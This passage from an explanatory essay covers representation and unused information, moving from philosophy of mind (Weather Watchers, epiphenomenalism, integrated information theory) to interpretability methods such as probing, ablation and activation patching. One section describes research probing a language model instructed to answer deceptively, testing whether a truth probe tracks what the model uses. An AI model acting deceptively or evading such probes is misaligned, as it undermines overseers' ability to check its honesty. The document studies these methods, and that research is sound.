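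Milligan would also rule out changes in what an agent believes is desirable, or believes would bring about something desired. If the first kind of change were allowed, even Gandhi would have had a disposition to commit mass murder, because he might have done so had he come to think it was right. If the second kind is ruled out, someone who wants the past to have been different has no disposition to change it, since she does not believe that anything she could do would help. At most, she has a disposition to *acquire* a disposition. Milligan notes that Smith (1998), in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, regards this distinction as a quibble.

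The restriction on beliefs about means seems too strict. Someone searching for her keys would go to the kitchen drawer if she learned they were there. Most people would say she is already disposed to fetch her keys, even though she does not yet believe that opening the drawer would help. But the Weather Watchers example does not depend on this restriction, because the Weather Watchers lack a body, and learning a new fact would not give them one.

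Milligan also gives the more ordinary example of a man whose friend has a new theory that some strange stuff on a distant planet is water. The man hopes the theory is right, and may want this very much for his friend's sake, although he can't affect what the stuff is made of. He would probably congratulate his friend if the theory proved correct, so the example is weaker evidence than Milligan suggests for a desire with no disposition to act at all. It does show that much of a desire can consist in what someone would feel and think.

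### Functionalist and interpretationist replies

A functionalist can drop the requirement that a desire lead to action. A Watcher's state could count as a hope for sun because it directs the Watcher's attention to gaps in the clouds and causes pleasure when the sun comes out and disappointment when it rains. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley thinks Strawson's story succeeds against the idea that wanting is a disposition to act, particularly as functionalists have used that idea. If he is right, functionalists can keep their general approach but have to look for the role of wanting inside the creature.

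This makes it harder to identify inner states. Imagine two Watchers, one that hopes for sun and another that dreads it. If they were animals that could move, we would see one go toward the light and the other into the shade. With the Watchers, we could say only that sunshine pleases one and distresses the other, and we would need to explain what makes a state pleasure without referring to what the creature seeks out. Strawson's answer is that the state feels pleasant. He holds that wanting is internally connected with pleasant and unpleasant experience, although Roughley doubts that he gives much argument for this.

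Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett have a different difficulty. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can reliably predict its behavior by attributing them to it, and a Watcher has no behavior to predict. An interpretationist could deny that it has beliefs, but that only repeats the view Strawson is attacking. It would be better to let the observer predict inner events as well. If we could decode a Watcher's brain waves as Putnam imagines, we could use the hypothesis that it hopes for sun to predict which waves will follow a gap in the clouds.

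The decoding has to be the right one, though. In *Mental Reality*, Strawson imagines a program that models the economy of Panama with charts. The same program might also model the wind around the Outer Hebrides if the shapes on the screen were reinterpreted. Considered only as a computation, it is no more about one than the other. A Watcher differs from the program in that the weather causes some of its thoughts through its senses, which would help an interpreter decide that they are about rain rather than, say, prices.

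Strawson does not think that such causes are enough for mental content. To explain why, he describes a man called Louis who is in a dreamless sleep. It is true that Louis believes water is wet, but Strawson defends the view that nothing in his brain has mental content at that moment, just as there is no music in a room where a CD of a Beethoven quartet sits in its box. If someone put the CD in a machine that turned its pattern into a light show, it would produce colors instead of music. On this view, a Watcher has thoughts because it has experiences, and the camera files have no mental content because the recording computer has none. Whether either of them acts is irrelevant. (Strawson presents this as an intuition and not an argument. Putnam, who reviewed the book, disagreed with most or all of it but admired its clarity.)

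### Thoughts that lead to other thoughts

Whether or not one accepts Strawson's view of experience, the Watchers differ from the recording computer because their states have many effects within their minds, though none on their behaviour. If a Watcher glimpsed blue sky instead of a dark cloud, it would stop expecting rain, its mood would improve, and it might start to wonder about tomorrow. Similarly, an X-worlder's pain makes him think of his family's honour.

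Now suppose we replace the picture that the camera took at ten past four. The picture from eleven minutes past will be the same as before. The two pictures may look very similar, but only because the same porch was in front of the lens both times. In terms of interventions, if *R*₁ is the earlier picture and *R*₂ is the later one, then

P(*R*₂ | do(*R*₁ = *r*)) = P(*R*₂ | do(*R*₁ = *r′*))

for any two pictures *r* and *r′*. A million stored pictures are therefore a million separate records, whereas a Watcher's glimpse of a cloud is one step in a train of thought.

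However, interaction alone is not enough to make a train of thought. Many video formats save space by storing only what has changed since the previous frame. If someone altered a frame while the computer was using it to compress the next one, the next stored frame would be different too. This does not make the recorder more like a Weather Watcher, because the earlier frame only helps the computer encode the later one in fewer bits, and the computer draws no conclusion from either.

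### A recorder that models the room

Suppose instead that the computer is indoors and runs a program that keeps a model of the room. It has no screen, speaker or network connection, and nobody will ever read its memory. For each new frame, the program does the following:

1. It uses the current model to predict what the camera will see.
2. It compares the prediction with the frame.
3. It changes the model to account for any mismatch.
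4. It deletes the frame and keeps the revised model.

When a cat walks behind the sofa, the frames no longer show a cat, but the model still includes one there, and the program predicts that it will come out at the other end. If the cat does not appear within a minute, the program updates the model to show that it has stopped. If we changed the entry from "behind the sofa" to "in the kitchen", the program would make different predictions. When the cat came out from behind the sofa, the program might conclude that there were two cats.

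This recorder has no more influence on the world than the original one, but its model constantly affects what happens inside it. The robot vacuum's finished model of human psychology, by contrast, had no further effects even inside the vacuum. On many use-based theories of representation, the room model is more plausibly a representation than the stored images are. The prediction program is a consumer of the model, and the model stands in for the room whenever the cat is out of sight. Rupert would probably disagree, because he holds that a representation must help produce behavior.

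The modelling recorder can also detect some of its own errors. Suppose a scratch on the lens looks like a dark figure beside the sofa. The original recorder stores this shape in every picture, and nothing in the computer can distinguish it from a person. The modelling program may also list it as a person. But if someone bumps the camera, the sofa will move in the frame and the shape will not. The program's prediction will fail, and a good enough program could infer that the mark is on the lens. Its earlier entry was then wrong by a standard the system itself applies.

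This does not mean the modelling recorder has a mind. It doesn't want the cat to come out, and its program may do no more than a weather forecaster's computer. Strawson would compare it to a pocket calculator, which can carry out a rational procedure without experiencing anything. Like the Watchers, though, it has states about the world, and what those states are about affects how they change its other states.

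### States with no effects at all

If lightning kills a Watcher just as it notices a gap in the clouds, that last thought has no effects, even within its mind. We would still call it a thought, because it would have led to others if the Watcher had lived. Epiphenomenalism makes the much stronger claim that events in the brain cause experiences, but no experience could ever affect the body or anything else in the mind.

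In 1874, the biologist Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which the engine produces but which does nothing to drive it. This view, called epiphenomenalism, has attracted people because the physical causes of behavior seem to be complete. If nerve signals fully explain why someone pulls her hand off a stove, the feeling of pain seems to play no part in causing the movement.

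The usual objection to epiphenomenalism concerns what we know and say about our own experiences. When a woman says "my hand hurts", we assume that she says so because it hurts. If epiphenomenalism is true, the pain contributes neither to her saying it nor to her believing it, and her brain would have produced the same words and belief without the pain. It is then hard to see how she knows that she is in pain, or how having experiences could lead anyone to write a book about them.

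An epiphenomenalist can answer that we can have good evidence for a thing without observing its effects. The porch light was a good sign that the camera had recorded a visitor, because the visitor caused both the light and the recording. Similarly, a single brain event might cause both the pain and the belief that one is in pain, which would make the belief reliable.

This answer is reasonable as far as reliability goes. But we know that the light and the recording go together because somebody could open the files on a few evenings and check, which works only because the files affect what the person sees. If experiences affect nothing, nobody has ever checked in this way that they accompany beliefs about them.

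David Chalmers replies in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that having an experience gives a person direct evidence of it, so she doesn't need to be affected by it to know about it, as she would with things around her. He adds that the experience can be part of what makes up her belief. This may explain how she knows about the experience, but it doesn't explain her report, because she would have said the same words without the experience. Frank Jackson defended epiphenomenalism about the felt qualities of experience in 1982 but later gave it up, partly because of this sort of objection.

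Strawson avoids the problem by taking experiences to be physical processes in the brain, which have effects like any others. He applies this to Benjamin Libet's experiments, which Libet took to show that the brain begins to prepare an action before the person consciously decides on it. Some people have worried that this leaves us with no control over our own machinery. Strawson replies that we *are* the machinery, so decisions that begin unconsciously are still our own.

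Even if epiphenomenalism were true, stored images would not be an example of what it describes, because an epiphenomenal experience could never affect anything. A picture on a drive could affect someone who opened it, and even an encrypted file can affect the power a chip draws while reading it.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi takes nearly the opposite position. His integrated information theory, first proposed in 2004, starts from the idea that to exist physically is to have causal power. Something exists in this sense only if other things can affect it and it can affect something. The theory adds that a conscious being exists for itself, so it must have causal power over itself, as a whole that cannot be reduced to separate parts. It identifies an experience with the structure of this power, so an experience with no causal power would be a contradiction.

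Φ (phi) is the theory's measure of the irreducible power. Its definition has changed several times, but a simplified calculation with two memory cells, each holding 0 or 1, shows the main idea. The first step is to work out how many bits the present state of both cells determines about their next state. The second is to cut the connections between the cells, by replacing whatever each receives from the other with a coin toss, and count how many bits remain.

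| Rule | Bits with the cells connected | Bits after the cut | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cell keeps its own value | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each cell takes the other's value | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The two cells that keep their own values are a small passive store. They hold two bits, but the cut between them makes no difference because neither cell ever affected the other. Adding a trillion more such cells would not change this. By this measure, the recording computer's stored images are not a single conscious thing, however many there are and however accurately they show the visitor.

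Φ depends on how a system's physical parts could affect one another, not on their effects outside the system, so a Weather Watcher could have as much Φ as an animal that moves. Even a silent cell can contribute if it would have responded to a signal. Φ also doesn't depend on what a machine's program represents, and Tononi and his colleagues argue that ordinary computer chips have very little of it whatever they are running. The modelling recorder would then have almost no experience on an ordinary chip, but might have more if engineers built the same model out of densely interconnected parts.

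Many researchers reject the theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have an enormous Φ while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, which Aaronson regarded as a reason to abandon the theory. In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience, though others who doubted it thought the label unfair. Φ is also practically impossible to calculate for anything as large as a brain. It is easy to calculate for the passive store, but the result shows only that the store's cells do not affect one another. The conclusion that the store has no experience depends on the disputed part of the theory.

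## Information that can be decoded from a neural network but is not used

Most of the unused records discussed so far, apart from the memories of the amnesic mice, have been imaginary, but neural networks provide real ones. A network calculates in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can copy these numbers while the network runs, and can often work out much more from them than from the network's answer. They can also change the numbers and see whether the answer changes, which is far harder to do in a brain.

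### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's internal activations. To find out whether the tense of a sentence can be decoded from a language model's activations, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through the model, saves the activations from one layer, and labels each sentence "past" or "present". She trains the probe on the activations from most of the sentences, without changing the model, and tests it on the rest.

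The simplest probe is the linear reader from the discussion of usable information. If **h** is the list of activations, the probe's probability that the sentence is in the past tense is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*)).

Here **w**·**h** means that the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights and the constant *b*. With activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (1.5, 1, −2) and *b* = 0, the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the probability is about 73%. If there are more than two possible labels, the probe calculates a sum *s* for each, and the probability of label *k* is

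p(*k*) = e^*s*ₖ / Σⱼ e^*s*ⱼ.

A probe's high accuracy on new sentences shows that the activations contain information that this kind of probe can use. The accuracy has to be compared with what guessing would achieve. If most words are not names, always answering "not a name" might score 86%, so a probe that picks out names of people and places with 93.5% accuracy would be 7.5 percentage points better.

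A probe's high accuracy does not show that the network uses the decoded information. The probe reads the network from outside, like the engineer who plugs the go-kart's drive into another machine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, reports that work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain. Critics soon asked how much of this catalogue described the networks rather than the probes.

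### Whether the probe has learned the answer itself

If activations preserve all the information in a sentence, a powerful enough probe can learn to extract any of it. In the extreme case, the probe could do all the grammatical analysis itself, using only the words, and its success would reveal little about the network.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorization. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, "dog" might always be labeled an adverb. Grammatical information doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorize each word's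 label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is only a tenth of a point better than the linear one at real grammar but far better at memorizing nonsense. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which part of a network seems to encode a property best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

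The control task has a weakness because its labels, though random, depend on the word, and the activations contain information about which word it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task must be due to the probe alone. The paper's own probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By that measure, it would be the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise.

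Control tasks are still useful if they target the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when transplanted. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing how early a state is. To rule this out, the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls.

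### Properties that the task did not need

Even a selective probe may find information that the network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks to classify whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For one set of networks, every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help to distinguish the three answers. A comparison set of networks trained on the same number of ordinary examples, with mixed tenses.

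Probes then predicted the tense of new sentences from the networks' activations, a task where chance accuracy was 50%. For one type of network, the probes' accuracy was 82.9% when the network had been trained normally and 82.8% when it had been trained on the past tense alone. The results were similar for predicting whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the lists of numbers that represented each word when the networks started training. Earlier training on a large body of text had produced these lists, and they already reflected tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same type of network with random numbers instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.8% after ordinary training and 63.1% after training on the past tense alone. The probe could still decode tense to some extent, about equally well whether or not tense could have helped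 the network.

In a cleaner, artificial test, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to determine whether two strings of letters both began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* at a random place in half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect from the activations, well above chance, whether a string contained a *c*. The probe did worse on smaller networks, although these performed the main task equally well. A network with spare capacity apparently keeps much of its input because nothing in its training removes it, as the recording computer keeps its pictures until the drive is full.

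These experiments show that the networks did not need the property. The networks may still have used it, since a network might rely on something that does not improve its answers. Testing this requires changing the activations.

### Removing a property from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property and measured what happened to the network's behavior. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the words around them. The method starts with an ordinary linear probe, whose weights **w** pick out a direction in the space of possible activations. Subtracting the part of **h** that lies along this direction gives

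**h**′ = **h** − [(**w**·**h**) / (**w**·**w**)] **w**.

For example, if **h** = (3, 4) and **w** = (1, 1), then **w**·**h** = 7 and **w**·**w** = 2, so **h**′ = (−0.5, 0.5). The probe's sum is now zero for this and every other **h**, so the probe can no longer distinguish between sentences. A new probe may still detect the property along a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore kept training new probes and removing their directions until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

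Removing anything from a network may harm it, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, in percent.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
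| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Where a phrase starts | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Where a phrase ends | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Without information about parts of speech, BERT got about 38% of its predictions wrong. The probes could also tell quite well where phrases start and end, but removing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property harmed BERT's predictions.

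To remove information about grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues took away 738 directions, nearly all that BERT's last layer has. Removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. They conclude that BERT relies on grammatical relations, but most of the damage may come from how many directions they removed.

BERT was right 94% of the time in these tests because it could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing part-of-speech information made BERT predict content words in place of many function words. In sentences they inspected, "and" became "rotate" and "of" became "say". Removing information about phrase boundaries still had little effect. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% without phrase starts and to 56.2% without phrase ends, slightly more than after random removal. Removing the same information from certain middle layers reduced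 accuracy more. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them in the last one. If so, the probe is finding information in the last layer that the network has already finished using.

Their method removes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT might still have used phrase boundaries in some other form.

### Leftover counts in a vision model

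A network that counts objects shows more clearly how information can become a leftover. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black squares and rectangles on a grid. It counted the shapes correctly in every training and test picture. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and keeps a separate list of activations, called a token, for each patch. An additional summary token collects information from the whole picture, and the network bases its answer on that token. A mechanism called attention moves information between tokens in each of the twelve layers.

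Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from a single token. They also used activation patching, which here means copying tokens from one run into another. Suppose one picture contains a square and a rectangle and another contains only the square. Copying the rectangle's token from the first run into the second at an early layer changes the second answer from 1 to 2, as expected, since this amounts to adding an object.

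At the middle layers, they copied the *square's* token instead. The answer again went from 1 to 2, even though the square is in both pictures. Copying the square's token the other way changed the other answer from 2 to 1. The token must have contained information about the rest of the picture.

| Layers | Can a probe read the count from an object's token? | Does transplanting that token change the answer? | Can a probe read the count from the summary token? | Does transplanting the summary token change the answer? |
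|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Poorly | Yes, if it adds or removes an object | Poorly | No |
| Middle | Only partly | Yes, even if the object is in both pictures | Yes, over 90% | No |
| Final | Yes, over 90% | No | Yes | Yes |

In Huang and Chang's study, probes recovered the count most easily from object tokens in the final layers, after those tokens had stopped affecting the answer. The tokens affected the answer in the middle layers, where the probes recovered much less. If Huang and Chang had used only probes, they might have wrongly concluded that object tokens matter most in the final layers.

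The middle-layer information seems rough. In one test, the first picture contained a rectangle and two squares, and the second contained only the rectangle. Transplanting the rectangle's token from the first picture into the second raised the answer for the second from 1 to 2, but never to 3. Perhaps each token holds only part of the count, and later layers combine the parts. Or the count may be in a form that cannot be decoded linearly, like the message in the earlier XOR example. Either would explain why a probe on a single token does badly although the network does well.

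Huang and Chang tentatively propose that the middle layers copy partial counts from the object tokens into the summary token. The summary token would then still be receiving new information, which would explain why replacing it makes no difference until later. By the final layers, the object tokens contain an accurate count, but attention apparently no longer passes it on. After the last layer, the count certainly can't be passed on, because the answer depends only on the summary token. The object tokens are then *unreachable* for the network, like the go-kart's log.

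The study covers one trained network and 20 pairs of pictures, so it is unclear how common this pattern is. But one example is enough to show that a probe can accurately detect what information a token contains and still mislead researchers about where the network uses that information.

### Which parts of a truth probe matter

A probe may also find a direction that the network does use, although much of what the probe responds to has little effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2, a language model from Google. They gave the nine-billion-parameter version factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. When given a random true statement and a random false one, the probe scored the true one higher about 98% of the time.

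Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements. So the direction has an effect, unlike BERT's phrase boundaries. To find out what carries the effect, Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a long list (16,384 in this case):

**h** ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ.

Each feature has a fixed direction **d**ᵢ, and *f*ᵢ measures how strongly it is active for a given statement. The probe's score is then approximately

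**w**·**h** ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ (**w**·**d**ᵢ).

One ranking of the features used the size of **w**·**d**ᵢ, which depends only on how closely each feature lines up with the probe. Another used how much a tiny change in each feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 16 features in the two rankings had only two in common, though chance would give an average of about 0.02 shared features.

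They then removed different sets of 16 features. They recorded how often the answer changed and how far the probe's own score moved. (The model always still answered "True" or "False", so they had not simply broken it.)

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Those that contribute most to the probe's score, given how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
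| Those high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Those most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Those to which the model is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most closely aligned with the probe moved its score about three times as far as the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. One reason is that alignment ignores how active a feature is. In an invented example, a feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while a feature with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 adds 1.5.

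The paper's title claims more than these results support. Removing the features that contributed most to the probe's score, once their activity was included, changed almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. So in this case the probe mostly read information that the model used. It would be a mistake to judge which features matter from the probe's weights alone. The gap was also smaller on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had held back, where removing features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers and removing an equal number of others aligned with the probe changed 8.5%.

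In a test on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model to answer "True" whether or not that is correct, so the experiment does not show that the model has a mechanism for honesty either.

### What the output scores reveal

Information that a network does not use can still reach its output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave pictures to three models that accept both images and text, and asked questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image? Reply in one word". A yes-or-no answer needs only one bit, but before producing a word, a language model computes a score, or *logit*, for every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, including thousands it is very unlikely to produce.

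Fedzechkina and colleagues trained probes on the hidden activations, on the scores for "Yes" and "No", and on longer lists of the highest scores. They also used a *tuned lens*, which translates the activations at each layer into provisional scores for the next word. The results below are for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, on pictures of simple colored objects.

| What the probe could see | Color of the object in question | Size of that object | Average error in counting the other objects |
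|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Hidden activations, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final scores for "Yes" and "No" | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| An equally long list of the highest final scores | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |

Probes could recover little beyond the answer from the two scores for "Yes" and "No". With a few dozen more scores, they could recover the object's color nearly as well as from the activations. This is partly unsurprising because the question often mentions the color, but the probes could also recover properties of the object that the question never mentioned, and some information about background objects.

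Several companies let users see the top 20 of these scores, and probes given only those 20 could still recover many properties better than chance. A probe trained on 100 queries beat guessing, and performance leveled off at about 5,000 queries. An outsider with access to the scores might learn something private from a user's photograph even though the question was about something else.

Whether the model *uses* this information depends on which effect is meant. According to Fedzechkina and colleagues, the information does not in practice change the probability of "Yes" or "No", so it is unused with respect to the answer. But the scores determine how likely the model is to produce every other word. Changing them therefore changes some probabilities outside the system, however slightly, which meets the definition of a content-dependent effect.

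A model that can hold a conversation may need the information later. If the next question is about the cylinder's size, activations that contributed nothing to the first answer may help with the second. These activations are ready to affect behavior even if no second question comes. The counting network always does the same task, so it never gets a second question that the information could help answer.

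### Why a large trace need not be an important one

The strongest patterns in a network's activations can mislead researchers, who often look for them and assume that they matter most. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when the network uses everything the researchers look for. The paper describes a small network that learned to compute two independent properties of its input. One required only a weighted sum and the other a much more complicated calculation. The network computed both perfectly on new examples, and its final step treated them in the same way.

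Just before that step, the easy answer accounted for more than 50% of the variation in the activations, and the hard answer for only about 5%. A plot of the activations along the directions in which they varied most would show obvious clusters for the easy answer and almost no sign of the hard one.

This is partly because the network learns easy properties first. When researchers trained a network on the hard property before the easy one, the gap narrowed. Hard properties can also be computed in more than one way. XOR, for example, can be computed with different sets of boundaries, and a network may spread its solution over several of them, so that no single pattern stands out.

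This matters when researchers compare systems. A common method calculates which inputs produce similar activations in each system, then checks whether the two sets of similarities match. By this measure, a network that answered both questions looked very similar to one that answered only the easy question, and very different from one that answered only the hard question. Even networks trained on the same hard question did not look particularly similar to one another.

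Lampinen and colleagues separate decoding from use further with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it first. The computer could use the data at every step while someone without the key could decode almost nothing. A camera file whose key is lost is just as hard to read, but a computer can't calculate anything useful with it unless someone chose a form of encryption that allows this.

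### The dispute about decoding brains

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain scans. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue. Researchers might show people pictures of faces and houses, then train a classifier to tell from the scans which kind of picture a person was looking at. If the classifier succeeds in some region, that doesn't by itself show that the region represents faces and houses, because the brain may not use the information the classifier found there.

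In 2019, J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein criticized inferring what brain activity encodes from what a classifier can decode from it. Lampinen and colleagues cite them among those who have pointed out that such inferences can be logically invalid. The classifier can combine signals from different places in the brain even if no single part of the brain does. It also uses measurements of blood oxygen, which nobody thinks the brain uses to identify what it sees. Faces and houses also differ in shape and brightness, so a region might respond to those differences without any other region using its response to tell faces from houses.

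Decodability can be evidence of representation without being proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier could decode faces from 95% of the regions that represent them and from 60% of those that don't. If a region is equally likely to represent faces or not before the test, a success raises the probability that it does from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%. A failure lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 11%. On these numbers, success is rather weak evidence that a region represents faces, while failure is strong evidence that it doesn't. Ravichander and colleagues similarly say that a negative result from a probe can be more meaningful than a positive one.

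That depends on the classifier being able to find what is there. If it would fail in half of the regions that do represent faces, a failure would prove much less. The middle-layer tokens of the counting network, for example, affected the answer although probes could read little from them. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for information about the routes that a language model did *not* choose in a simple artificial world. The main probe got 2.0% of matched pairs right, while a predictor that saw only the text and the model's choice got 19.5%. Sion concludes only that this probe failed to find the information, not that the model lacked it.

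The reply therefore leaves open how strong the evidence is, and researchers can strengthen it by intervening. Lampinen and colleagues take what they call a pragmatic view, in which activity counts as a representation to the extent that it meets two conditions: researchers can reliably decode the expected content from it, and changing it alters behavior in the expected way. For example, reactivating the pattern for a stimulus should produce the response to that stimulus even when the stimulus is absent. The experiment in which mice froze under the laser came close to meeting the second condition, because the light made them fear a box they were not in.

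By this standard, the final-layer object tokens do not represent the count, although a probe can read the count from them more than 90% of the time. They would represent it at the least demanding of Baker and colleagues' levels, which requires only that a state carry information. Many researchers who disagree about decoding may accept the same experimental results and differ only over which of these standards a state must meet to count as a representation.

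### A leftover state and the recorder's drive

The final-layer object tokens resemble the recording computer's files. They contain accurate information about a scene, an outsider can extract it, and the network's answer would be the same if they held something else. A theory such as Millikan's requires a representation to have a consumer, and nothing in the counting network has the function of reading these tokens after the last layer, just as nothing in the bumping go-kart has the function of reading its log.

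However, the files are raw images, while the tokens contain the result of a calculation. The pixels don't explicitly encode the number of objects, and a linear reader would have trouble extracting it from them. In this respect the tokens are more like the vacuum's model of human psychology than its video. Also, nothing ever used the camera files, whereas earlier versions of the same object tokens helped to produce the network's answer, so the final count is something like working left over from a calculation.

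Unused information is also much harder to locate in a neural network than on a computer. An owner can unplug a drive full of pictures without affecting the rest of the computer, but a network usually spreads each piece of information over many activations, which also carry other information the network needs. This is why Elazar and colleagues had to compare each removal with a random removal. Networks also have no published format, as image files do, so a probe has to learn the code from labeled examples. Somebody must therefore already know the right answers for many inputs.

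Activations also rarely last. The counting network calculates new ones for each picture and need not keep the old ones, so they are hardly *records* unless someone saves them. The network's tendency to produce the same leftover activations for the same picture does last.

That tendency makes the leftover easier to use than the go-kart's log, which would need a new program to interpret it. An engineer could attach a new output to the counting network's object tokens and train it on labeled pictures, much as one trains a probe. The count would then affect what the network does, although the layers that produce it had not changed. If she trained the whole network further, the training might connect the count to the answer even if she didn't know the count was there.

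## How to show that stored information has no effect

A researcher can show that a network contains some information with one working decoder. Showing that the network does not use the information is much harder, because it requires showing that no change to the stored content would alter any relevant output on any input. The usual test is ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a system's internal state to see whether its behavior changes. If the behavior stays the same, the state may be unused, or the test may have missed its effect. Some interventions also make an unused state look important.

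### Copies and backups

Suppose a program keeps three copies of a visitor log and answers queries using the version that most of them share. Altering any one copy doesn't change the program's answer, so each copy seems to have no effect, although the answer depends entirely on the three together.

Brains can behave similarly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a region that helps mice plan movements. The region exists in both halves of the brain, and activity in each predicts what the mouse is about to do. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the planning period ended.

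Language models also compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a seven-billion-parameter model, one at a time, while it completed 1,209 factual sentences. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because ablating it has a weak effect.

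Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same compensation on ordinary text when they ablated single attention heads, the units within an attention layer. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it more than made up for the missing head, so the model did better without that head.

The best-studied example is the language model GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help copy the right name, Mary, into the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss, and their direct contribution to the answer rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups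 together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part when researchers examine each part separately in the intact network. They therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and look for heads whose effect has grown. Their method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

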